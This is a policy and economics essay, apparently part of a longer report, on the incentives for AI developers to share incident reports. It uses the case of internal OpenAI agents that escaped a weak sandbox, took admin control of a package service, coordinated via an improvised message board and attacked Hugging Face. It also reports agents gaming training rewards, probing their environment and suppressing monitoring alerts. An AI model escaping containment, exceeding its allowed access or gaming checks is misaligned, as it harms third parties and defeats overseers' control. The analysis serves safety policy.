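The most useful list of missing facts came from Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubt that state law required any report of this incident. They summarise Casper's questions as being about how impressive or concerning it was. OpenAI only partly answered those questions in its first announcement.

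Casper asked what the sandbox was like and how hard it was to escape. In July OpenAI called it "a highly isolated environment" with access only to a package service. The August report made the sandbox look much weaker. Agents had first used that service to reach the internet in May, and had gained administrator control of it in June. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. The same weak point had failed repeatedly, but a reader in July could have pictured one brilliant escape from a strong sandbox.

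He also asked what prompts and incentives the agents had. Some outsiders tried to work this out from public material. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren't just…*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued from the published ExploitGym prompts that the agents had violated their instructions. Wijk and colleagues later confirmed that the instructions restricted agents to one intended vulnerability. But the published prompts could not show how much pressure the impossible tasks had created. OpenAI reported that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

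Casper also asked how the models differed from the ones customers use, and specifically whether they were "helpful-only" models, which developers train to comply without refusing. The investigators found that neither model was helpful-only. OpenAI later estimated that its production set-up, with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

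Finally, Casper wanted to know how hard it was to stop the agents. Stopping them took OpenAI several steps. On 20 July the company removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. By 23 July staff had reported that the whole family of internal models was shut down, but they then found another saved version and shut it down on 29 July.

Most of these answers took five weeks to arrive. In the meantime, other developers were deciding whether their own tests were safe to run.

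### The report, field by field

Each of these answers belongs in a field of an incident report. For each field, the table lists what readers can learn, what a rival can gain, and a vaguer wording, modelled on the Hugging Face case, that would keep most of the lesson. The reward signal is the score used in training to indicate which of a model's attempts succeeded.

| Field | Safety lesson | Competitive intelligence | Coarser wording |
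|---|---|---|---|
| Model identity and release status | Whether customers are exposed | Existence, family and likely launch date of an unreleased model | "An internal research model. Customers had no access." |
| Capability shown | What a sandbox or an outside defender must withstand | How far ahead the developer is, and at what | "Agents can defeat a standard sandbox without human help." |
| Training stage and reward signal | Which training practices encouraged the behaviour | The kinds of tasks and rewards that produce a strong model, and those that fail | "Training sometimes rewarded agents for getting around broken tasks." |
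| Test environment | What let the agents out, and what pushed them to try | Tests in use, number of agents, computing budget per task | "Some tasks were impossible, and isolated agents shared one service." |
| Safeguards switched off | Whether the same failure could happen in the product | How the model behaves without filters, and how much the product depends on them | "Misuse filters were off for the test but are on in the product." |
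| Detection method | Which signals worked and which monitors missed the problem | Monitoring tools and their blind spots | "An alert about account activity caught it. Reasoning monitors were not running." |
| Time to detection | How long such a failure can continue unnoticed | A weakness to mention to the developer's customers | "More than a week, after staff had missed earlier signs." |
| Repair | What other developers should change | Delays, diverted staff and new training techniques | "We separated the agents' networks and extended monitoring to tests." |

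The coarser wording works best for describing the test environment. Any developer that reads "isolated agents shared one service" can look for shared services without knowing that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents or how long each could run.

Leaving out details works worst for reports about training. A developer that reads "Training sometimes rewarded agents for getting around broken tasks" learns only that a problem exists, which it probably suspected already. To act on the report, its engineers would want to know which tasks were involved, how often this happened, when the behaviour took hold and which change to the rewards reduced it. Those details come close to training instructions that a competitor could follow.

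Vague wording can also mislead without being false. OpenAI wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team did so on 19 July, eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI connected the activity to the intrusion on 20 July, when it contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of them. Being vague about the time to detection spares a company embarrassment more than it protects a secret, so outsiders should insist on a number.

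### Three routes to a rival's advantage

A competitor can gain just by learning that something is possible. Research is expensive partly because most directions fail, and knowing that another company has succeeded removes some of the risk. Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that leaked test results can guide competitors towards research they would not have thought promising. She puts detailed reports of cyber incidents at frontier developers in her most sensitive category, though mainly because they could expose weaknesses to thieves.

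In the Hugging Face case, competitors learned that hundreds of agents could divide up a complicated project and pursue it for days. The leading developers may have known this already, since Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. The news was probably more useful to companies further behind.

A report can also help a rival copy or avoid a training method. OpenAI disclosed that, while training the models involved, it had asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the test set-up, copied the original and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. OpenAI also believes that training agents to cooperate through an official tool led some of them to do so through unofficial channels when the tool was absent.

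Competitors about to train their own teams of agents can now watch for this from the start, without having to discover it themselves. Knowledge of what does not work is called negative know-how, and here it is the same as the safety lesson. Competitors could also copy the persistence that the incident vividly demonstrated, which OpenAI presents as valuable for solving complex tasks.

The last way an incident report can help a competitor is by helping it win customers. Its sales staff can tell customers that a developer took eight days to notice an attack by its own agents, and they need no technical detail to do so. Parts of OpenAI's August report read like a response to this kind of sales pitch, because they repeatedly assure readers that the product has safeguards the test lacked.

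Hugging Face's first disclosure shows how easily a safety lesson can also be a sales argument. The company had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests, so it switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights are free to download. It advised defenders to have such a model ready before an incident. The advice is sensible, but it also favours the kind of model that Hugging Face distributes. The company did add that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

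Disclosing a dangerous capability can also win the developer customers, because it advertises how powerful the model is. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Developers may therefore be less reluctant to reveal what a model did than how they trained it or how long they took to notice the incident.

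### Why distillation makes capability news more valuable

A company that learns what a rival's model can do still has to work out how to build one that can do the same. It can skip part of that work through distillation, which means sending the rival's model a large number of prompts and training its own model to produce similar answers.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes Chinese companies distilling American models on an industrial scale, using deception to gain access to them. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation has helped cut that lead to four to six months. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, has said that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model in developing Kimi K3.

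Distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, makes an incident report more useful to a competitor. The competitor has to choose what to copy, because prompts cost money and a suspicious pattern of them can get its account blocked. If a report shows that a model is unusually good at long projects with many agents, the competitor knows where to focus its prompts.

Outsiders cannot distil a model without access to its outputs, and OpenAI restricted access to the internal model after the incident. The report therefore helps with distillation only if a released model has similar abilities, and even then the product's filters may block the most dangerous ones.

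Transcripts are different because they are model outputs. The ones the investigators read often ran to many millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and they included raw reasoning. A single transcript of the kind Schulman requested would be of little use as training material, but the full set would give competitors a large sample of output from a model they could not otherwise access. That is one plausible reason for OpenAI's limit of 30 raw passages.

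### Whether the conflict is overstated

A sceptic could reply that most of what other developers need from the Hugging Face incident has nothing to do with how OpenAI trains models. Three of the four areas in OpenAI's repair plan are security, monitoring and incident response. The company already had monitors that checked agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Competitors can start monitoring their own tests right away without learning anything about OpenAI's models.

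The flawed package service, Artifactory, made by the software company JFrog, is an even better example for the sceptic. OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog, which issued repairs that benefited every other customer. As with an airline's faulty valve, the flaws were in a supplier's product, and fixing them revealed nothing about OpenAI's technology.

The sceptic is therefore largely right about containment and monitoring. This leaves the developer's reputation to protect, along with technical details that could help attackers until someone fixes the vulnerability. A developer that cites trade secrets when refusing to share lessons about containment and monitoring deserves suspicion.

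Anyone with an account can probe a released model such as GPT-5.6 Sol for weaknesses, so a report about it often confirms what competitors could find out themselves. But most of the agents in this attack ran on a model that no outsider, including the investigators, could query. OpenAI had also given some agents far more reasoning time than its products allow, and had removed the filters. Probing a product reveals little about how an internal model behaves under those conditions.

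People also change employers and take their knowledge with them, as Schulman's career shows, and so does his company, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer founded. Yet he had to ask publicly for a transcript. Former employees know how a developer generally works but not what happened there last month, so hiring spreads mostly general methods, and it does so over years. From an incident report, all of a developer's rivals can learn a specific, current fact at once.

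### Where the lesson is the secret

The conflict is hardest to avoid when a training method caused the failure. If OpenAI had not disclosed that it trained its agents to collaborate, it could have described the message board but not explained why agents were so ready to use one. It disclosed the cause but withheld the details of the training. Its graph of agents' attempts to probe their surroundings, for example, shows the rate rising over "some part of training". That is enough to warn another developer, but probably not enough for it to reproduce the problem or test a fix.

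Sharing repairs to a model's behaviour raises the same difficulty. OpenAI is expanding its use of automated graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task and stopping safely or asking for clarification. Other developers need to know about such repairs to prevent similar incidents. But these repairs also make a model a better product, because customers don't want an assistant that spends days on an impossible request. A developer that shares an effective repair may be giving away an improvement it could have sold.

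In other incidents the ability itself is the lesson, so a developer can't warn people without disclosing that the ability exists. Defenders needed to know that agents could find unknown flaws and cooperate to exploit them, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for publishing early findings. The developer can leave out the model's name and test scores, but if only two or three companies could have built such a model, competitors will guess which one did.

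Delaying a report makes this last kind of secret less sensitive, because news that a model has some ability is worth little to rivals once the model has been released or they have matched it. If foreign competitors are four to six months behind, a report that arrives half a year late does the developer almost no commercial harm. But the other leading developers are much closer, and they would spend those months running similar tests without the warning.

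## When a company gains by sharing an incident with a rival

A developer that tells a rival about an incident gives away competitive intelligence, but it may also protect itself, because a serious accident of the same kind at the rival may lead regulators to restrict every developer and make customers wary of AI in general. The rival may also send back warnings of its own. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that sharing incidents and near misses helps AI companies learn faster and avoid repeating each other's mistakes.

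Whether the company gains overall depends on how these benefits compare with the costs. In a simple model, sharing a report pays when

pS + V > L + qR.

Here p is how much the report lowers the chance of a serious accident at the rival, and S is what that accident would cost the sharing company. V is the value of the lessons the rival sends in return. L is what the sharing company loses because the rival learns about its technology and plans, q is the chance that the report leaks to the public, and R is what a leak would cost.

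The figures in this table are illustrative and in millions of dollars. A later section looks at measured costs of public failures.

| | Full report | Redacted report | Redacted report, nothing in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer accidents at the rival (pS) | 0.02 × 500 = 10 | 0.01 × 500 = 5 | 5 |
| Lessons in return (V) | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Competitive loss (L) | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Risk of a leak (qR) | 0.10 × 50 = 5 | 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
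| Net result | 15 − 25 = −10 | 7.5 − 6.5 = +1 | 5 − 6.5 = −1.5 |

The company withholds the full report. Redaction halves the safety value but cuts the competitive loss by four-fifths, so the company gains slightly by sharing the redacted version. If the rival shares nothing in return, the company is better off withholding that version too.

The example probably sets V too low. An accident of its own would presumably cost the company at least as much as a rival's would, so if the rival's reports were equally useful, V would be at least 10 for a full report and 5 for a redacted one. Doubling V doesn't change any of the three decisions. But a low V may be realistic, because the company hands over its report now in return for reports about incidents that haven't happened yet and may not apply to it.

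Redaction helps only if it removes competitive value faster than safety value. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting failures of AI agents, recommends replacing narrative text with categories broad enough that many reports fall into each, and acknowledges that this loses detail. But if a training method caused the failure and the redacted report omits that method, p might be only 0.2 percentage points. The benefits would then be $3.5m against the same $6.5m of costs, so the company would withhold the report.

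### Taking without giving

The inequality counts V as a gain from sharing, but a rival may be able to read the company's report without sending one back. Suppose companies A and B each have one redacted report. If both share, each gains $1m. If only A shares, A loses $1.5m and B gets lessons worth $2.5m. Each company therefore does better by withholding, whether or not the other shares. In this prisoner's dilemma, neither shares, although both would have gained from an exchange.

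Economists studied this problem in computer security after the US government began encouraging industries to set up centres for sharing information about breaches. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each choose how much to spend on security and how much of the resulting knowledge to share. In their model, a breach costs a firm a fixed amount, whatever happens to the other firm. They deliberately left out any profit a firm might make from its rival's breach, noting that such profit alone would discourage sharing.

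In the simplest case, knowledge from the other firm directly replaces a firm's own spending. Suppose each firm would spend $10m on security alone, and each shares half of what it learns. Each then needs to spend only $6.67m, because the other's contribution is worth another $3.33m. Now suppose A stops sharing but B continues. B must spend $10m again, half of which still benefits A, so A can cut its own spending to $5m. A is as secure as before and has saved $1.67m by withholding.

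Both firms save money if someone can enforce sharing, but Gordon and colleagues conclude that if the firms choose freely, the only equilibrium (an outcome in which neither firm can gain by changing its choice alone) is no sharing. They reach this result even though their model has no equivalent of L or qR. They also cite a 2002 survey in which about 48 per cent of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10 per cent notified a sharing centre.

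As a remedy, they propose that the sharing organisation charge each firm a fee for the other's actual losses from breaches, and pay each firm a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected if both invested and shared as much as they should. This would effectively make S equal to the rival's whole loss. But the organisation would need to verify the actual losses and estimate what they should have been. The fee would also be hard to apply to AI near misses, which by definition cause no loss to charge for.

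Free riding can also leave companies with less to share. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little exploratory AI safety research, because they pay for it upfront and others benefit. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may even delay entering a market to learn from rivals' experiments. A developer that expects to hear about its rivals' failures may likewise spend less on finding its own.

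### Two stable outcomes

Companies that expect to deal with each other again have more reason to share. Suppose that after each exchange there is an 80 per cent chance of another, so that A and B can expect five exchanges. Each chooses either to share first and continue for as long as the other does, or never to share. The table shows the total expected gain in millions of dollars, with A's gain first.

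| | B reciprocates | B never shares |
|---|---|---|
| **A reciprocates** | 5, 5 | −1.5, 2.5 |
| **A never shares** | 2.5, −1.5 | 0, 0 |

If A expects B to reciprocate, A should share, because 5 is more than 2.5. If A expects B never to share, A should not share either, because losing nothing is better than losing 1.5. Both sharing and both withholding are therefore stable, so the companies could remain stuck withholding even though each would prefer that both shared. This is a type of coordination game called a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

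In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who then worked at OpenAI, examine whether companies would develop AI responsibly under competitive pressure. They note that repeating a prisoner's dilemma can make its payoffs more like those of a stag hunt. They identify five things that favour cooperation: trust that others will cooperate, a large gain if everyone does, a small loss from cooperating alone, a small gain from exploiting someone else's cooperation, and a large loss if nobody cooperates.

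Their framework makes it possible to calculate how much trust A needs. Let t be the probability A assigns to B reciprocating. A should share when

5t − 1.5(1 − t) > 2.5t,

which is true when t is above 37.5 per cent. A company in this example should therefore share even if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to let it down, because it loses little by trying once.

That result depends on the relationship lasting. If the chance of another exchange falls below 60 per cent, B gains more by learning from one incident without sharing anything in return than by continuing to cooperate, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid AI progress could have this effect, because a company that expects to pull far ahead soon has less to fear from later retaliation.

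A also has to be able to tell whether B is reciprocating. An airline can assume that a competitor with hundreds of aircraft has near misses to report, but an AI developer that hears nothing from a rival for six months cannot know whether the rival had no serious incidents, missed them or kept them to itself. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that agreements in general have this problem. Their model also treats cooperation as all or nothing, whereas a company can send a report that technically counts as sharing but contains little detail.

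### Whether a rival's accident hurts or helps

So far S has been positive, meaning that a rival's accident costs the company money. S is positive when customers and regulators blame the whole industry, and negative when customers move from the company that failed to its competitors. Both can happen after the same accident. If new rules cost a company $700m but it gains $200m of business from its rival, S is $500m. If the rules cost it only $100m, S is minus $100m, and the company forgoes a $100m gain for each such accident it helps the rival prevent.

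In the redacted example, sharing doesn't pay unless S exceeds $400m, even when the rival reciprocates. Between $400m and $650m, sharing pays only if the rival reciprocates. Above $650m, it pays even if the rival sends nothing, so the company doesn't need to trust the rival to reciprocate.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, provides a formal case of a negative S. The model concerns businesses that build products on another company's AI model, such as travel agencies with chatbots, and ordinary failures such as bad advice. With two firms, the first sells

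(2 − γ − 2c₁ + γc₂) / (4 − γ²)

units per customer, where c₁ and c₂ are the firms' costs per unit, including the cost of accidents, and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 to 1. The first firm's sales and profits rise when the second firm's costs do. The effect on sales is more than five times as large when γ is 0.9 as when it is 0.2. A firm whose product is nearly interchangeable with its rival's therefore has the most to gain from the rival's accidents.

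Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, for which S could be positive and very large. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a catastrophe at one developer that destroys every developer's business. Even then, each developer considers only its own share of the danger it creates. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three competing developers get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, while a rule binding all of them would extend it to 69 months. These figures depend heavily on assumed risks, and the model covers the speed of development rather than incident reports. But a company deciding whether to share a report also leaves out harm to others, because pS includes only its own losses and not those of other developers or the public. It will therefore withhold some reports that would do more good than harm overall.

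*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two competing firms facing a disaster that would permanently end both their profits. Under some conditions, the only equilibrium is for both to keep racing. The firms are more likely to slow down if the danger is greater or if they care more about future profits. Similarly, a developer deciding whether to share an incident may discount S heavily if it urgently needs its next product launch, because the accident might not happen for years while L is immediate.

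*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts prepared for the state, suggests that incident reporting may work better for "common interest risks", where those who report share an interest in doing so. An incident in which a model almost escaped its developer's control fits this description, so companies have more reason to warn each other about it than about a chatbot's embarrassing mistake, which usually doesn't fit.

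### Airlines and the reverse prisoner's dilemma

*Why is aviation so safe?* (Ranson, 2026) describes airline safety as an "anti-Prisoner's Dilemma". Two airlines choose whether to share safety information with each other and the public. If neither does, each earns $1m. If both do, more people fly and each earns $2m. If only one does, it wins customers and earns $3m while the other makes a loss. Sharing is the better choice whatever the other airline does, so the only stable outcome is that both share, and neither has to trust the other.

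Ranson calls this analysis simplistic, and its weak point is the $3m figure. That figure depends on passengers seeing which airline shares and rewarding it, which they can hardly do when airlines share anonymously and avoid advertising their safety.

A better explanation for airlines' willingness to share is that their reports are commercially harmless, so L is close to zero. With L at zero in the redacted example, sharing brings $5m against $2.5m even if the rival never sends anything. S is probably positive for airlines too, as Savage's Taiwanese example suggests. Airlines may be in the situation Ranson describes, but for different reasons. AI developers cannot reach that situation by copying airlines' good intentions if L stays high for them.

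### When similar companies share more

Tsoy's result suggests that companies with similar products should be the least willing to help each other, but Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) found the opposite in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, two firms choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set prices. Sharing exposes a firm to leaks that drive customers away. But it also makes customers more confident in the other firm, which can then charge more, so the firm that shared faces less pressure to cut its own prices.

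This relief from price competition is worth more when products are close substitutes, so firms with similar products share more. Larger firms also share more, because any increase in demand or price applies to more sales. When one firm shares more, the other responds by sharing more too, whereas Gordon and colleagues found free riding. If a firm can commit to sharing before its competitor enters the market, it shares more than it otherwise would, to encourage the competitor to enter.

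These results depend on information sharing reassuring customers. If it makes them less confident, neither firm shares anything. Gal-Or and Ghose also consider what happens when a shared lesson lowers the rival's cost of serving each customer, which lets the rival undercut the firm that shared it. If this effect is large enough, a firm shares less when its rival shares more, and free riding returns.

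Product similarity can therefore encourage sharing if a lesson increases demand for both companies' products, or discourage it if the lesson mainly makes a rival's product cheaper or more reliable. Frontier developers sell fairly similar models, and a repair that stops agents from wasting days on impossible tasks would plausibly lower a rival's costs. A way to prevent agents from attacking outsiders would do more to protect confidence in all the developers. However, Gal-Or and Ghose's mechanism works only if customers know about the cooperation, and they have little chance of finding out when companies share incidents confidentially.

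### Why the leader stays quiet

Sharing the same incident can harm some companies more than others. A developer that is ahead has more to lose from L and may gain less from what its rivals can teach it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this using a developer that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and can publish a warning. Although the warning contains no technical details, a rival can infer from it that the developer may have made progress, because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often. The rival may then decide to speed up its own research.

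Ding cites a case in which rumours were enough to prompt a competitor to act. OpenAI reported that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

Ding's worked example compares two levels of reward for reporting a hazard. At the lower level, 18 per cent of advanced developers with evidence of a hazard publish a warning, compared with 28 per cent of less advanced ones, and the rival accelerates after 61 per cent of warnings. The higher reward raises the reporting rates to 33 and 50 per cent, but the rival then accelerates after every warning. The lower reward slightly reduces the overall risk of an accident, whereas the higher one increases it.

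Adding a confidential channel to the first case works much better. The developer can use it to warn the people who can fix the problem, such as makers of vulnerable software, without the rival knowing. Some advanced developers switch to it, and the rival accelerates after only 8 per cent of the remaining public warnings. Accident risk falls by more than six times as much. These numbers are illustrative, like those in the tables above, and the benefit depends on the channel not leaking.

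Confidentiality of this kind helps less when the rival itself needs the warning, because a developer cannot both warn a company and keep the warning from it. An intermediary could pass on the lesson without naming its source, which would reduce both L and the chance of a leak, though the rival might still guess the source. The leading developer is likely to meet new dangers first, so its reports could be the most useful to everyone else, but in Ding's model it is also the most likely to withhold them.

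## What a publicly known AI failure costs the developer

In the sharing calculation above, R stood for what a company loses when an incident becomes public, and S for what a rival's accident costs the rest of the industry. Economists usually estimate such losses from share prices, because investors try to price in all the consequences of bad news, from refunds to new regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic have been private companies, so most share-price evidence comes from other industries. The best evidence for frontier developers is what regulators and prosecutors have done.

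### How an event study works

An event study estimates how far a piece of news moved a company's share price, beyond the movement of the market. The researcher takes a period before the news, often from about 200 to 60 trading days earlier, and works out how the share normally moves with the market. This gives an expected return for any later day:

expected return = α + βR_m

Here R_m is the market's return that day, β is how strongly the share responds to the market, and α is the share's expected return when the market is flat. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. If β is 1.2, α is zero and the market falls by 1 per cent, the expected return is −1.2 per cent. If the share falls by 4 per cent, the abnormal return is −2.8 per cent. The researcher adds up the abnormal returns over an event window, commonly from the day before the news to the day after. A longer window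 includes the trades of investors who react slowly, but also the effects of more unrelated news.

A fall in one company's share price after an AI failure is weak evidence that the failure caused it, because share prices often move a lot for no obvious reason. Suppose a company's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points a day. Over three days, the standard deviation is 2 × √3, or about 3.5 points, so the share would have to fall by roughly 7 per cent before a researcher could rule out ordinary noise with 95 per cent confidence. Averaging 100 unrelated cases reduces the noise to 0.35 points, which is low enough to detect an effect of 1 per cent. Averaging also reduces the effect of coincidences, such as poor earnings published on the day of the failure, because they are unlikely to occur in all 100 cases.

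*How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), from the consultancy Brattle, describes a problem that averaging does not solve. Researchers often compare a company with an index of its industry, but the same news can move the share prices of the other companies in the index. Suppose a failure lowers a developer's share price by 4 per cent and raises its rivals' by 1 per cent because investors expect them to win its customers. Measured against those rivals, with β at 1, the developer appears to have lost 5 per cent. If the rivals instead fell by 1 per cent because the news frightened investors away from the whole industry, the developer would appear to have lost only 3 per cent.

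### Share prices after AI failures

Event studies of AI failures are scarce, and the most striking result comes from only five American banks and financial firms. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports an average cumulative abnormal return of −21.04 per cent for these firms. The financial industry as a whole lost 0.13 per cent over three days.

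A fall of 21 per cent is far too large to be the ordinary noise described above, but the average covers only five companies, so one disastrous case could account for most of it. The companies with AI incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than those without, and investors may have been selling their shares for that reason. These companies also used AI rather than selling it, as a frontier developer does. The study is better evidence that an AI incident can coincide with a very large loss than that it typically causes one.

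The best-known case of a developer losing value is Alphabet, Google's parent company. In February 2023, Google published an advertisement in which its new chatbot, Bard, wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Reuters reported the error on 8 February, and Alphabet's shares fell by 7.7 per cent that day, losing about $100bn of market value. The S&P 500 fell by 1.1 per cent. If Alphabet's β was about 1.1, its abnormal return was roughly −6.5 per cent, more than three times the daily variation assumed above.

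Investors probably did learn something about Alphabet that day, but it may have had little to do with Bard's astronomy error. Microsoft had presented a Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology the day before, and on the 8th Google held an AI event in Paris that many observers found lacking in substance. An investor who concluded that Google was behind would have sold the shares even if Bard had made no error. On that reading, capability disclosure caused the loss, and the error mattered mainly as a sign that the product was not ready. An event study cannot separate these explanations, because the events all fall inside the same window.

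### Breaches and air crashes

Research on data breaches covers many more companies and finds much smaller losses. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004) estimated that companies lost 2.1 per cent of their market value in the two days after announcing a breach, while companies selling security products gained about 1.4 per cent. Later studies with larger samples mostly find average losses of around 1 per cent.

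How much a company loses depends on the type of breach. Campbell, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2003) studied 43 breaches and found that companies lost more than 5 per cent of their market value when attackers reached confidential data, with no clear effect when they did not. If AI incidents follow the same pattern, a developer has much less to fear from disclosing a near miss than from disclosing a leak of its customers' conversations.

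Airlines' average losses after a crash are also modest, even though crashes are more violent events. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) found that an American airline lost about 1 per cent of its share value after a serious crash, much less than the crash cost society. Savage reports that they also estimated a temporary loss of demand equal to 10 to 15 per cent of one month's traffic, or about 1 per cent of a year's. In a Taiwanese study he cites, the airline that crashed lost about 22 per cent of its monthly demand for two and a half months, or about 5 per cent of a year's. He adds that such figures may be too low, because an airline can win back some passengers after a crash by cutting its fares.

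Investors seem to care who was to blame. Mitchell and Maloney (1989) found that airlines lost value after crashes that were their own fault but not after other crashes, and that higher insurance premiums explained only part of the loss. This gives a company a commercial reason to publish the cause of a failure when it wasn't at fault and to be vague about the cause when it was.

Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998) studied how airline crashes affected rival airlines, comparing rivals by how much their routes overlapped with those of the airline that crashed. Rivals with a lot of overlap did better than those with little, which tended to lose value. This is probably because a crash makes some people fly less and others switch airlines, and only an airline on the same routes can pick up the ones who switch.

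Most frontier developers sell chatbots, coding tools and access to models to the same businesses, so the airline result suggests that a developer's closest competitors may gain from its failure. They would lose if regulators or customers blamed the whole industry. The 0.13 per cent fall across the financial industry is weak evidence for this second outcome, but it is too small and comes from too few incidents to be conclusive.

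### What share prices miss

OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so nobody can run an ordinary event study of how the attack affected its share price. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, but Microsoft's share price depends mostly on its other businesses.

A private developer might first lose customers. A rough comparison is the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. CrowdStrike still reported a retention rate of 97 per cent for the autumn quarter, less than half a percentage point lower than before, after offering customers extra products and more flexible terms. Much of the cost therefore took the form of discounts. An AI developer might lose a larger share of its customers, because a business that buys access to an AI model can usually switch more easily than one that has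 installed security software on every computer.

Legal costs are easier to observe, and they have grown quickly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in a single week of October 2026. The states' suits concern ChatGPT's effects on its users, including children, not escaped agents. They show that a company can face many lawsuits without publishing an incident report.

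### California's suit against OpenAI

Fifteen state attorneys general responded within two weeks to OpenAI's disclosure that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face attack. According to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), they told the company to keep everything "relating in any way" to the intrusion, which is a common first step towards a lawsuit. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, wrongly states that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model. A company that discloses an incident also has to deal with errors like this in how others describe it.

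The California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* covers both the failure and what OpenAI said. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and ignored or missed signs that agents had already got out. OpenAI would face the claims about the failure no matter how candid it had been.

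California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI misled the public for years about its monitoring and its secure test environments. It also alleges that the company obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI did tell the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had made only 27 of these incidents public.

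That number shows how hard it is to separate the penalty for disclosure from the penalty for silence. OpenAI gave the figure to investigators, and within weeks the state put it in a public lawsuit, where it made headlines. But the figure is damaging mostly because of the gap between 80 and 27. If OpenAI had already published all of them, the state could still have used them to show that OpenAI had poor control of its models, but not that it was hiding something.

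The penalties the state wants could also depend more on OpenAI's statements than on its agents. Xinhua reports that California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. California courts can count misleading statements by how many people received them, though. In 2022 an appeals court there upheld penalties of $302m against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each violation. If OpenAI had misled 100,000 customers about its safeguards, the maximum penalty would be $500m. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the alleged violations and to change how it tests models, and either order could cost more than the fines.

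*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. The company's spokesman pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports it had published. The complaint also draws on OpenAI's publications, citing its October report that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. Attorney General Rob Bonta would have had a weaker case if OpenAI had not published these findings.

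### The federal demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026) first reported that the agency had sent demands to both companies (*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

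The FTC has not penalised either company, so the effects so far are legal fees, demands on executives' time and uncertainty. The timing can make that uncertainty expensive. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, the day the company was pitching its stock market flotation to investors. Anthropic has said that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

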